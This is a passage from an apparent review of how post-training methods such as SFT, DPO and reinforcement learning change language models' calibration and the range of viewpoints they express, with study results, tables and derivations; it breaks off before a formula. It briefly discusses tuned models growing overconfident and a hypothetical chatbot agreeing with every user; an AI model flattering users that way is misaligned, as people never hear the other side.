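The averages hide large differences between models. With the chat template, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a calibration error of 0.11, up from 0.06 in its base version. The smallest Gemma model's error rose from 0.06 to 0.42. It answered 58% of questions correctly, so 0.42 is about the error it would have if it were certain of every answer it chose.

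### Evidence from free-form answers

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) grouped answers by meaning to measure a model's confidence. This measure comes closest to the spread of content that a regularizer might preserve. In more than 650 experiments, they sampled 50 answers to each trivia or mathematics question at temperature 1. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the base model and its SFT version were better calibrated than the DPO version.

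They attribute the good results to the pretraining loss function. Suppose a model is 70% confident on two-answer questions that it gets right 60% of the time. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its average log loss from 0.696 to 0.673, so pretraining favours the change. A reward for correctness instead favours always giving the likelier answer. If that answer is right 60% of the time and the model gives it with probability $q$, the average reward is $0.4+0.2q$, which is highest at $q=1$.

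Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume, without a full proof, that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. An adjustment is easy only if the model can predict the mix of its own answers before it starts writing, which is plausible for the capital of France but not for a problem that takes a page of working. As they expected, base models that reasoned step by step were poorly calibrated in mathematics. They were underconfident, since their most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a modest share of the samples.

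*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted confident errors on 22,267 factual questions in five pairs of base and tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The base models made 38 to 104 errors with at least 95% confidence, while the tuned models made 560 to 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. Part of the increase is because tuned models are highly confident much more often, including when they are right. Among answers with at least 95% confidence, the share of errors rose from 3–4% in the base models to 11–26% in the tuned ones. A calibrated model would get at most 5% of these answers wrong, so the tuned models were clearly overconfident, but by less than the raw counts suggest.

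Huang and colleagues sampled each confidently wrong answer ten more times, and 68% of the tuned models' errors came back unchanged. Semantic entropy, the spread of sampled answers over meanings, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but 0.51, close to chance, in tuned ones. The tuned models' underlying probabilities may still have carried some information that the samples didn't reveal. The samples were drawn at a temperature of 0.7, which makes common answers even more common, and ten samples are too few to distinguish a probability of 98% from one of 99.9%.

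The choice of measure can even reverse the trend. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model on trivia questions after each stage of tuning, with these calibration errors:

| Source of confidence | After SFT | After DPO | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
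| Semantic entropy, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |

DPO and reinforcement learning made token probabilities less reliable but made rescaled entropy and stated confidence more reliable. Rescaled entropy isn't a probability, so its calibration error is hard to interpret, but the improvement in stated confidence is a real exception to the general pattern.

### After training with verifiable rewards

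In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO and tested it on competition problems. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. Accuracy rose by less, so a version of calibration error that counts only overconfidence increased from 0.312 to 0.362.

A model can be fully confident in its correct answers to training problems and still be well calibrated, but it is miscalibrated if it is just as confident when it gets new problems wrong. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found this difference after training Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had incomplete information. On these questions, the error in its stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose from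 40% to 63%, closer to that confidence. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

Reasoning before answering complicates these measurements. By the time a model writes its final answer, its reasoning has usually settled on one, so the answer's tokens have a probability near 1 even if the reasoning was uncertain. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) gives this as one reason reinforcement learning can't repair calibration by itself. Training can only reinforce responses that the model already produces, and those already give the final answer a very high probability. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that a model trained by reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it reasoned. After it reasoned, however, its confidence was better at identifying reliable responses than the confidence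 of models trained in other ways.

### Which part of tuning is responsible

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so by Nakkiran and colleagues' argument it should do little harm to calibration. Controlled comparisons support this. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on identical data with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and only SFT produced well-calibrated confidence. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* found that GRPO improved accuracy more than SFT did but left the model overconfident.

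Olmo 2 doesn't fit this pattern, because its token probabilities already had an error of 0.163 after SFT. Tan and colleagues found the base model better calibrated. If its error was near 0.03, as it was when the base model rated the finished model's answers, SFT caused most of the increase. A KL penalty towards the SFT model could then have prevented only the increase after SFT, which was about 0.05. The training data may explain the difference between the studies. SFT calibrates a model to the answers in its training set, and in *Know When You're Wrong* those were the correct labels for the tasks. A general collection of example conversations doesn't guarantee correct answers. More uniform wording after SFT could also raise token probabilities without raising the model's confidence in the facts it states.

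The chat template's effect varies between tests. In the MMLU results above, it accounts for about a sixth of the rise in calibration error. In Huang and colleagues' tests, removing the template cut Mistral 7B's confident errors from 1,630 to 864, compared with 63 for the base model. Removing it eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral 7B and 85% for Llama 3 8B. These figures don't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the tuned parameters are the main cause in their tests too. Their counts also vary between experiments on the same questions. Qwen3-8B made 1,768 confident errors in one and 924 in another.

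Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a related effect in stated confidence. They showed tuned models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Average stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply than when it appeared in the user's message. Moving the answer into the user's message also reduced calibration error by 0.18. But they tested all four options for every question, and three of the four are wrong, so anything that lowered confidence across the board would have reduced the error. The result shows that the format inflates confidence, but it doesn't show that the models' confidence ratings are better at separating right answers from wrong ones when the answer comes from the user.

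Reward models can add their own bias. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models often favour answers that express high confidence, correct or not. At a small $\beta$, the optimal policy would amplify even a slight bias such as this, as it amplifies small leanings among labellers.

The paper's remedy adjusts the reward by

$$w\,(r-\bar r)\,(s-0.5),$$

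where $s$ is the confidence the model states, $\bar r$ is a running average of the reward and $w$ sets the strength. High confidence then earns a bonus when the answer scores above average and a penalty when it scores below. Raising $w$ from 0.5 to 1 cut Llama 3 8B's calibration error on science questions from 0.070 to 0.009, at the cost of slightly lower scores for following instructions. AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.58, so the stated numbers came closer to the model's overall accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones any better.

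### Changing only the regularizer

Few experiments change only the KL penalty or the entropy bonus. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* varied only the entropy bonus, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with no KL penalty and entropy weights of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002. Training made both right and wrong answers more probable and narrowed the gap between them. Both effects were weaker at larger entropy weights. An objective that rewards randomness lowers probabilities almost automatically, so the wider gap at larger weights is better evidence that the bonus preserved useful information. However, the paper didn't calculate calibration error. Slocum and colleagues' method also changes only the regularizer, and its calibration results are discussed later with the other new objectives.

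*Where to Look* (2026) varied only the KL penalty, for an agent that must move through a scene to a requested viewpoint and stop there. The rate of false stops was 2.4% after SFT, 10.9% after GRPO with $\beta=0.05$ and 23.5% with $\beta=0.01$. This fits the prediction that a weaker penalty does more harm, although a decision to stop is only loosely comparable to confidence in a factual answer. The agent's success rate also fell, from 24.8% to 15.0% and 9.4%, so the weaker penalty was associated with worse performance overall.

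In DPO, the penalty may not limit confidence at all. The loss on a pair of answers always falls as the gap between the chosen and rejected answers grows, so if each pair has only one judgement, no finite gap is optimal, whatever the value of $\beta$. Huang and colleagues ran DPO on Mistral 7B for ten passes through the data. Between the first pass and the last, calibration error rose from 0.282 to 0.410 and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. With a cap on the gap, set lower where the reference model was less certain, accuracy stayed at 47.6% and calibration error reached 0.363. The cap reduced confident errors by only 2.4% after one pass.

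### Rescaling the probabilities

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. It chooses the temperature $\tau$ that makes a model's probabilities best fit a set of questions with known answers. In the two-answer example, where the reward is the chance of being right, training at $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the log-odds by roughly $1+\frac{1}{2\beta}=6$. A temperature of 6 therefore undoes most of the damage:

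| Reference model | Optimal policy, β = 0.1 | After scaling with τ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 92% | 60% |
| 70% | 99.2% | 69% |
| 80% | 99.94% | 77% |
| 90% | 99.996% | 85% |

Temperature scaling also works well on real models, at least on familiar questions. Tan and colleagues used it to reduce the calibration error of the finished Olmo 2 model on trivia from 0.212 to 0.029, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.173 to 0.023. Because adjusting a single number achieved this, much of the miscalibration on those questions must have been a matter of scale. But the best temperature depends on the questions. When they fitted it for Llama on one dataset and used it on another, the error was 0.089 higher on average.

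The base model can provide a reference that doesn't need known answers. An earlier method, DACA, chooses a temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities close to the base model's on multiple-choice questions where both pick the same answer. Tan and colleagues extend the idea to free-form answers. The tuned model writes the answer, and the base model computes the probability of each token in it. Across five datasets and three models, this cut calibration error by an average of 56%, but the improvement was uneven. For Olmo 2, the error fell to 0.027 on the trivia questions but only from 0.446 to 0.213 on SQuAD, another question-answering dataset. Since the confidence comes from the base model, the method's success doesn't show that the tuned model kept any of it.

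Their second method reveals more about the tuned model. It applies a linear transformation, trained to reproduce the base model's activations, to the tuned model's final-layer activations, then feeds the result to the base model's output layer. This cut the error by 50%, nearly as much as using the whole base model, and it worked about as well on datasets that the transformation hadn't been trained on. Tan and colleagues infer that tuning doesn't entirely remove the information needed for calibration. This seems right for short factual questions, since a linear transformation can only use information already in the activations. They didn't test long answers or complex reasoning.

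### Rewarding accurate confidence

A different approach is to train the model to state its confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, has the model give an answer and a confidence $q$, and sets the reward to

$$R=c-(q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is highest at $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. In the 60/40 example, giving the first answer with a confidence of 60% earns 0.36 on average, while claiming 100% earns only 0.20.

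The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an accurate probability gets the best expected score. Damani and colleagues prove that the penalty also has to be bounded. With a logarithmic score instead, giving the first answer at 60% confidence would earn $0.6-0.673\approx-0.07$. Giving an obviously wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn 0, so the model would get more reward for the wrong answer.

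They trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward and compared it with a model trained for correctness alone. The table gives results on the multi-paragraph questions used in training, and its last two columns give averages over six other datasets.

| Model and source of confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Error, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
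| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The stated confidence of the model trained for correctness was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, but the model's token probabilities separated the two better than RLCR's stated confidence did. On these questions, ordinary training had inflated the model's uncertainty estimates but not erased them. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.52, so rescaling them would have helped little. A separate classifier that read the finished solutions reached 0.78, so the text still contained signs of which answers were doubtful.

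RLCR doesn't restore a spread of answers. In the 60/40 example, the rewards are 0.36 and 0.16 when each answer is given with the stated confidence that maximizes its reward. The difference is 0.2, the same as under the original reward. If the reference model already states the right confidence, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ still gives the first answer 92% of the time and adds that it is 60% sure. Damani and colleagues used no KL penalty, so their objective did even less to keep the second answer. For a factual question, this is arguably the better outcome, since users get the more likely answer and a warning that it may be wrong.

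Ma and colleagues found that RLCR led to lower accuracy in mathematics than GRPO. They argue that in an overconfident model, the update that improves accuracy partly opposes the one that improves calibration. Their method, DCPO, applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and a separate calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. Part of the target for those tokens is the fraction of sampled answers in the group that were right, such as 62.5% if five of eight were right. Across five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy and reduced Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128.

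Calibration error can improve while a model's stated confidence gets worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked RLCR, DCPO and a third method, CoCA, during training. Their Brier scores and calibration errors improved while AUROC got worse. The models' stated confidence had low entropy, so they tried few different values for each question, and there were few values for training to reinforce. Adding an SFT stage beforehand doubled the number of values the models tried and improved all three measures without reducing accuracy.

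## Viewpoints models express by default and on request

Measuring calibration requires a correct answer, and a question such as whether a town should build a tram line doesn't have one. The three forms of pluralism described by Sorensen and colleagues provide other standards: matching the distribution of a population's answers (distributional), covering every reasonable view in one response (Overton) and answering from a particular view on request (steerable). A model can meet one standard and fail another. For example, if a model always argues for the tram line by default but can argue equally well against it on request, it is fully steerable, but its default answers have no spread.

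### What a KL penalty could protect

The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model on the training prompts. If those prompts ask for an opinion without naming a side, the penalty limits changes to the default mixture of views, so it preserves distributional pluralism to the extent that the reference model had it. But it may hinder Overton pluralism. If the reference model's answers usually favor one side, answers that cover both have a low probability under that model, and the penalty discourages them.

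Steerability depends on how the model answers prompts that request a viewpoint, such as "argue against the tram line". If training includes no such prompts, the objective doesn't constrain the answers to them, and those answers change only through updates to the parameters that all prompts share.

If training does include them, the outcome depends on what labellers reward. Suppose the reference model follows the instruction 95% of the time, but pro-tram answers still earn 1.39 more reward, the gap that corresponds to an 80/20 split. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal odds in favour of the tram line are $\frac{5}{95}\times4^{10}$, or about 55,000 to 1, so the model almost never follows the instruction. It would follow the instruction more than half the time only if $\beta$ were above $\ln 4/\ln 19\approx0.47$. If labellers instead reward answers for following the instruction, this problem doesn't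 arise at any $\beta$.

### Training towards one side

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested how training that favours one side of a disagreement affects a model's default viewpoint and its steerability. They used CDEval's 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open, that reflect opposite poles of a cultural value. The six values, which include individualism, acceptance of hierarchy and avoidance of uncertainty, come from Geert Hofstede's research on differences between national cultures.

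For each value, Dierking and colleagues trained one copy of a model to choose one pole and another to choose the opposite pole, making 12 runs per setup. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, RLHF to Llama 3.1, and DPO to GPT-4.1 mini. Training used 1,417 multiple-choice questions, none of them about work or family. The test questions included every question on those two topics.

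They measured three things:

- The default is the action the model considers more likely when the prompt names no perspective.
- For steerability, the prompt describes a pole and tells the model to answer accordingly. A question counts as steerable only if the model obeys for both poles.
- For recognition, the prompt describes a pole and asks which action expresses it. Again, the model has to be right for both poles.

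The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 before training, after SFT, and after a further round of training described below. In the free-text tests, the model answered in its own words and another language model rated its stance from 1 to 7. A score of 4 means balanced, and 7 means full agreement with the pole the model was trained toward (for the default) or asked to express (for steerability).

| Measure | Before | After SFT | After recognition training |
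|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses trained pole by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable to both poles | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes both poles | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-text default | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-text steerability | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The starting 50% averages runs towards opposite poles, so it doesn't mean that the model was neutral. The 0.9% understates how often models follow instructions, because a model that always chooses the trained pole follows half of them but scores zero. On work and family questions, the final models chose the trained pole 99% of the time and were steerable on about 1% of questions, so the effect wasn't limited to familiar topics.

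### How the penalty's strength mattered

The DPO runs show most clearly that $\beta$ can affect steerability and the default differently. The model remained steerable on more than 80% of questions at $\beta=2$, but on fewer than 25% at $\beta=0.05$. (These $\beta$ values are the inverses of those Dierking and colleagues report.) The default collapsed almost completely at every setting. The judgements were unanimous, and in that case DPO sets no limit on the gap between two answers, which may be why a larger $\beta$ didn't protect the default.

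In the RLHF runs, a stronger penalty did keep the models closer to their original default views. Llama chose the trained pole on 52% of questions at $\beta=0.2$, 69% at 0.05 and 90% at 0.02. Under the strongest penalties, the models mostly stayed on whichever side they had favoured before training. The formula for the optimal policy predicts this when the reward gap is small relative to $\beta$.

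Multiple-choice steerability fell at every $\beta$, and faster under weaker penalties. Free-text steerability fell more under the stronger penalty, from 6.28 to 4.31 at $\beta=0.1$ but only to 5.38 at $\beta=0.001$. Dierking and colleagues conclude that this loss varied with the length of training, not with $\beta$.

The form of the penalty may be partly responsible. Dierking and colleagues calculated it only on the split between the two listed actions, so it didn't discourage the model from moving probability away from both of them to other text. An ordinary KL penalty covers all possible text and would have penalized this shift. At $\beta=0.1$, the two answer letters together ended up with only 13% of the probability, and the judge accepted 69% of the free-text answers as valid. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, because each setting had only one run.

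Dierking and colleagues also weakened the training signal by reversing the preferred answer on a quarter of the questions. The reward model still learned to favour the majority's side on almost every question. At $\beta=0.001$, the policy chose the trained pole on 93% of questions, compared with 92% with unanimous labels. With 45% of the preferences reversed, the typical reward gap was 0.01 or less, yet the policy chose the trained pole 70% of the time. At that $\beta$, even a gap of 0.01 multiplies the optimal policy's odds of choosing the favoured answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

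### Unable or unwilling

A model might fail to follow an instruction to take a view because it can't recognize which answer fits that view, or because it recognizes the answer but doesn't give it. On most questions where steering failed, recognition had failed too. Dierking and colleagues then trained the collapsed Llama models only on recognition questions, covering both poles. Steerability rose from near zero to 95%, while the default answer stayed on the trained pole for 90% of questions. They infer that the two abilities are closely linked. Because the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, they don't conclude that losing one ability causes the loss of the other.

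"Can't recognize" probably overstates what the models had lost. Random guessing would get both poles right on about a quarter of questions, but the models did so on 11%, which suggests that they often picked the trained answer regardless of the prompt. When told to argue for the opposing pole in free text, the final SFT models still leaned towards that pole, with an average score of 5.12. Training seems to have overridden the instruction without erasing the models' knowledge of the other view.

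A second experiment used 719 political survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans have opposing majorities. SFT towards one group's answers reduced Llama's steerability from 46% to 31% but raised its recognition from 13% to 33%, so the two don't always change in the same direction. Recognition training then raised steerability to 66%.

These experiments isolate one pressure that commercial training combines with many others, including rewards for following instructions. Dierking and colleagues don't present the experiments as a description of deployed chatbots. The models were also small and trained only on multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4 wrote the CDEval questions. The results show that one-sided training can damage steerability, but they don't show how much ordinary preference training damages it.

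*POW* (2025), an audit of the political positions that released models will argue for, found that most lean left and liberal by default. Most were also unwilling or unable to argue for authoritarian positions, or for positions that combine free markets with social liberalism. Newer models aren't necessarily narrower, since the range of positions widened with each generation from Llama 2 to Llama 4.

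### Matching a population

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early study of default opinions, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They asked nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and compared each model's probabilities with the American public's answers. Their similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for how far apart the options are. If everyone chose "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always chose the next option would score 0.67, and one that always chose "not at all" would score 0.

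Each of the 60 demographic groups studied gave answers closer to those of the general public than any of the models did. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.772 for similarity to the answers of very conservative people and 0.768 for very liberal people. The later text-davinci-003, tuned by reinforcement learning, scored 0.661 and 0.711 for the same two groups. It typically gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option, and its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates but did not reflect the disagreement within those groups. Telling models to answer as a member of a group improved the match modestly, but the models still represented some groups better than others.

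Sorensen and colleagues made a similar comparison with pairs of base and tuned models, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions. On questions from international surveys, tuning increased Llama 2 13B's distance to American respondents from 0.37 to 0.53, and Gemma 7B's from 0.36 to 0.52. American and Japanese respondents were 0.26 apart, so even before tuning, both models were further from Americans than Japanese respondents were.

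Both studies measure the probabilities that models assign to answer letters. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether the same opinions would appear in ordinary conversation, where a chatbot can discuss several positions at once.

### Covering several views in one answer

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* relays the argument that standard tuning is compatible with Overton pluralism because long answers usually include several perspectives. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how many perspectives chatbots' answers include. They recruited 1,208 Americans to answer questions from a pool of 60 contested ones, vote on one another's statements and rate how well the answers of eight chatbots represented their own views. They used the votes to group participants by viewpoint. An answer counted as covering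 a viewpoint if the people who held it gave the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

The chatbots covered between 35% and 41% of viewpoints on average. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would score 17%, so a typical answer represented two or three out of about six. Taking the best of all eight chatbots for each viewpoint raised coverage to 69%. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues weighted viewpoints by how many people held them, the average was 48%, below the 52% a model would get by representing only the largest group each time. They suggest large groups may be harder to satisfy because their members' ratings vary more.

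The benchmark didn't include base models, so it can't show whether tuning raised or lowered coverage. Lake and colleagues' comparison suggests that, after tuning, a single answer contains some of the variety that was previously spread across several answers. The new figures show that these single answers still leave out a lot, at least according to people who hold the missing views.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) breaks people's free-form responses into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's answer covers. Coverage fell when the prompt disclosed the user's own belief. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues on similar grounds that matching a population's preferences is not enough. If 60% of users supported a tram line and a chatbot agreed with every user, its answers would match the population's preferences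 exactly, but no user would hear the other side.

### Comfort and challenge in advice

Models can also give a narrower range of responses to a person's problem. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) compared human and model replies to 1,280 requests for advice on Reddit. They sorted the replies into five types, according to whether they comfort or challenge the person and whether they help the person face the situation and decide for themselves. Constructive reassurance made up 46.2% of the human replies and between 91.3% and 99.8% of those from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Reddit users had favoured the human replies used in the comparison, so these don't represent the advice people give in general.

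Kumar and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on a larger set of situations. The share of constructive reassurance was 26.9% in the base model, 70.2% after SFT, 78.2% after DPO and 74.0% in the final model, so most of the shift came before preference training. The final model offered constructive challenge at least once in six attempts in only 7.9% of the situations that called for it. Guidance drawn from the human reply raised this to between 21.7% and 23.1% on a matched set of situations.

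Kumar and colleagues then restored the variety by training the final model to imitate the human replies. The effective number of reply types rose from 2.33 to more than 4, about the same as for the human replies. But where the human reply had been a constructive challenge, the imitation models produced harsh or hopeless replies 57–68% of the time. In a blinded study, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked the imitation models above the original only about a quarter of the time, even when judging which reply would help more in the long run. The raters were predicting how replies would affect other people, so the study doesn't measure whether the advice helped.

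### Should a model mirror opinion?

This result counts against using human variety as the target for advice, but it is the right target for other uses. Sorensen and colleagues give the examples of piloting a survey and simulating a population, where a model that left out minority answers would be misleading. They argue for increasing pluralism in many cases as well as measuring it, but they don't want random variation in settings such as customer support. Santurkar and colleagues are more cautious and warn against blindly optimizing their score, because a model that matched the public perfectly could also reproduce its biases.

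Some developers aim for neutrality instead. Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote Meta's goal of making Llama 4 a model that can explain both sides of a contentious issue and "doesn't favor some views over others". They cite arguments that true neutrality is impossible, and point out that a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out minority views. Among seven of their models, raters in an earlier study tended to see those that covered more viewpoints as more politically slanted ($r=-0.41$ between coverage and perceived neutrality). Seven models are too few to establish a general trade-off.

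Others argue that a model should present only views with reasonable support. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes pairing coverage with validity, the share of the model's stated views that people support or consider defensible. If people support five views and an answer presents two of them plus two others, its coverage is 40% and its validity is 50%. Padding an answer with fringe positions would lower its validity. Sorensen and colleagues also worry about false balance and suggest that models state how much support each view has. Both proposals depend on who decides which views are reasonable.

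*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) argues that even varied answers can share a questionable assumption. A model might discuss a planning question from several perspectives while assuming that anyone can judge a street's accessibility from an image, regardless of what disabled residents experience there. The paper accepts that pluralism needs limits, but calls for setting them through a public process that people can challenge.

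### The base model as a sample of opinion

Preserving the base model's distribution doesn't avoid these choices, because its training data has its own slant. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used language models to classify samples from the training data of Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. In the pretraining data, left-leaning documents were between 1.7 and 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. The classifier missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in validation tests, so the true imbalance may be larger.

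Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data correlated strongly with those the models expressed ($r=0.88$), and the correlation was already present in most of the base models. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, found a similar pattern for 32 US Supreme Court cases, where the positions of eight tuned models correlated with those in pretraining data but not strongly with public opinion. Neither study changed the data to see whether the models' positions would change too, and Xu and colleagues had only an approximation of the training set for most of the models they tested.

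The imbalance was greatest in Olmo 3's SFT data, where left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to 1, although fewer than 3% of the documents leaned either way. A KL penalty towards the SFT model would help preserve any political lean the model had acquired by the end of that stage.

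## Objectives that set the spread directly

In ordinary preference training, the chosen reward and penalty determine the mixture of answers. Four recent methods instead start with the mixture the optimal policy should have and use an objective designed to produce it.

### Matching the labellers

Xiao and colleagues want the policy to give each answer as often as labellers would choose it, so an 80/20 split among labellers should become an 80/20 policy. They call this preference matching, and in terms of the reward it means $\pi(y)=e^{r(y)}/\sum_{y'}e^{r(y')}$. To find an objective with this optimum, they add an unknown regularizer $R$ that depends only on an answer's probability:

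$$\max_\pi\;\sum_i \pi_i\,\big(r_i+R(\pi_i)\big).$$

At the maximum, $r_i+R(\pi_i)+\pi_iR'(\pi_i)$ must be the same for every answer. Under the desired policy, $r_i$ equals $\ln\pi_i$ plus a constant, so

$$R(\pi)+\pi R'(\pi)=-\ln\pi+\text{constant}.$$

The left side is the derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$, and integrating gives

$$R(\pi)=-\ln\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The two constants don't change the optimum, because $C_1$ adds the same amount to every answer and $C_2/\pi$ averages to a constant, $C_2$ times the number of possible answers. The remaining term, $-\ln\pi$, averages to the entropy, so preference matching is an entropy bonus with $\alpha=1$ and no KL penalty. The derivation shows that no other regularizer of this form would work.

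In natural language, this policy gives some probability to every possible string of tokens. The vocabulary of OPT-1.3B, one of the two models in the study, has 50,272 tokens. Suppose ten of them are sensible one-token answers to a question, each scoring 5 points more than the rest. Each sensible answer is then 148 times as likely as a nonsensical one, but the nonsensical ones together still get 97% of the probability. Longer answers make this far worse, and a reward model trained on sensible text may not give nonsense low scores. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity on its own text was about 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF, and its output didn't read like human writing. The increase was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, from 5.48 with ordinary RLHF to 7.15.

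Their conditional variant uses the reference model to identify sensible text. With a threshold $c$, the regularizer becomes

$$R(y)=\begin{cases}-\ln\pi(y) & \text{if }\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\ge c,\\[2pt] -\ln\dfrac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} & \text{if }\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)<c.\end{cases}$$

The optimal policy is proportional to $e^{r}$ for answers whose reference probability is above the threshold $c$, and to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r}$ for answers below it. Two answers above the threshold keep the labellers' odds, even if the reference model strongly favours one of them. An answer just below the threshold loses a lot of probability relative to one above it. For example, if $c=0.3$ and labellers prefer an answer with reference probability 0.29 by 80 to 20 over one above the threshold, the policy's split is 54 to 46.

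The formula applies the threshold to whole answers, but the experiments presumably applied it to each token, because they used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 and hardly any hundred-token answer has a probability that high. If so, the policy is guaranteed to match the labellers only among answers in which every token passes the threshold, and at $c=0.3$ at most three tokens can pass at each position.

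Xiao and colleagues measured the match by generating two answers to each test prompt and calculating the KL divergence between how the policy and the reward model split probability between them. Compared with ordinary RLHF, the conditional variant reduced the average divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The OPT result comes from a run with $\beta=0.1$, which in this method multiplies the rewards by ten, so the policy came closer to a much sharper version of the labellers' preferences. Without the multiplication, OPT's divergence fell from 1.17 to 0.89.

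Even 1.57 is a poor match, since the divergence would be only 0.69 if labellers were evenly split on every pair and the policy always gave the same answer. The answers also grew longer, from an average of 108 tokens to 254 for Llama and from 110 to 229 for OPT. This may be partly because $-\ln\pi$ is never negative, so each additional token above the threshold can add to the score. Entropy, apparently averaged per token, fell in both models, although the longer answers may have had more total entropy. The study didn't measure whether the content of the answers became more varied.

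### Separate weights for entropy and the reference model

Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, keeps the reference model in the objective but gives it a weight of its own. It splits the KL penalty into its entropy and cross-entropy parts:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]+a\,H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}],\qquad \pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/a}\,e^{r(y)/a}.$$

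Here $a$ is the total weight on entropy. In the notation used so far, it equals $\alpha+\beta$, because a KL penalty already includes an entropy bonus of weight $\beta$. Setting $a=\beta$ gives ordinary RLHF. Slocum and colleagues write $\alpha$ for what we call $a$.

When labellers split 80/20 between two answers and the reference model gives both equal probability, SPL with $a=\beta=0.1$ favours the majority's answer by about a million to one. Raising $a$ to 1 reproduces the 80/20 split exactly. If the reference model instead favours the minority's answer by 90 to 10, SPL with $a=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ still gives the majority's answer 76% of the time, while an ordinary KL penalty with $\beta=1$ would give it only 31% of the time.

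The same steps that lead to DPO turn this into a loss on recorded pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one:

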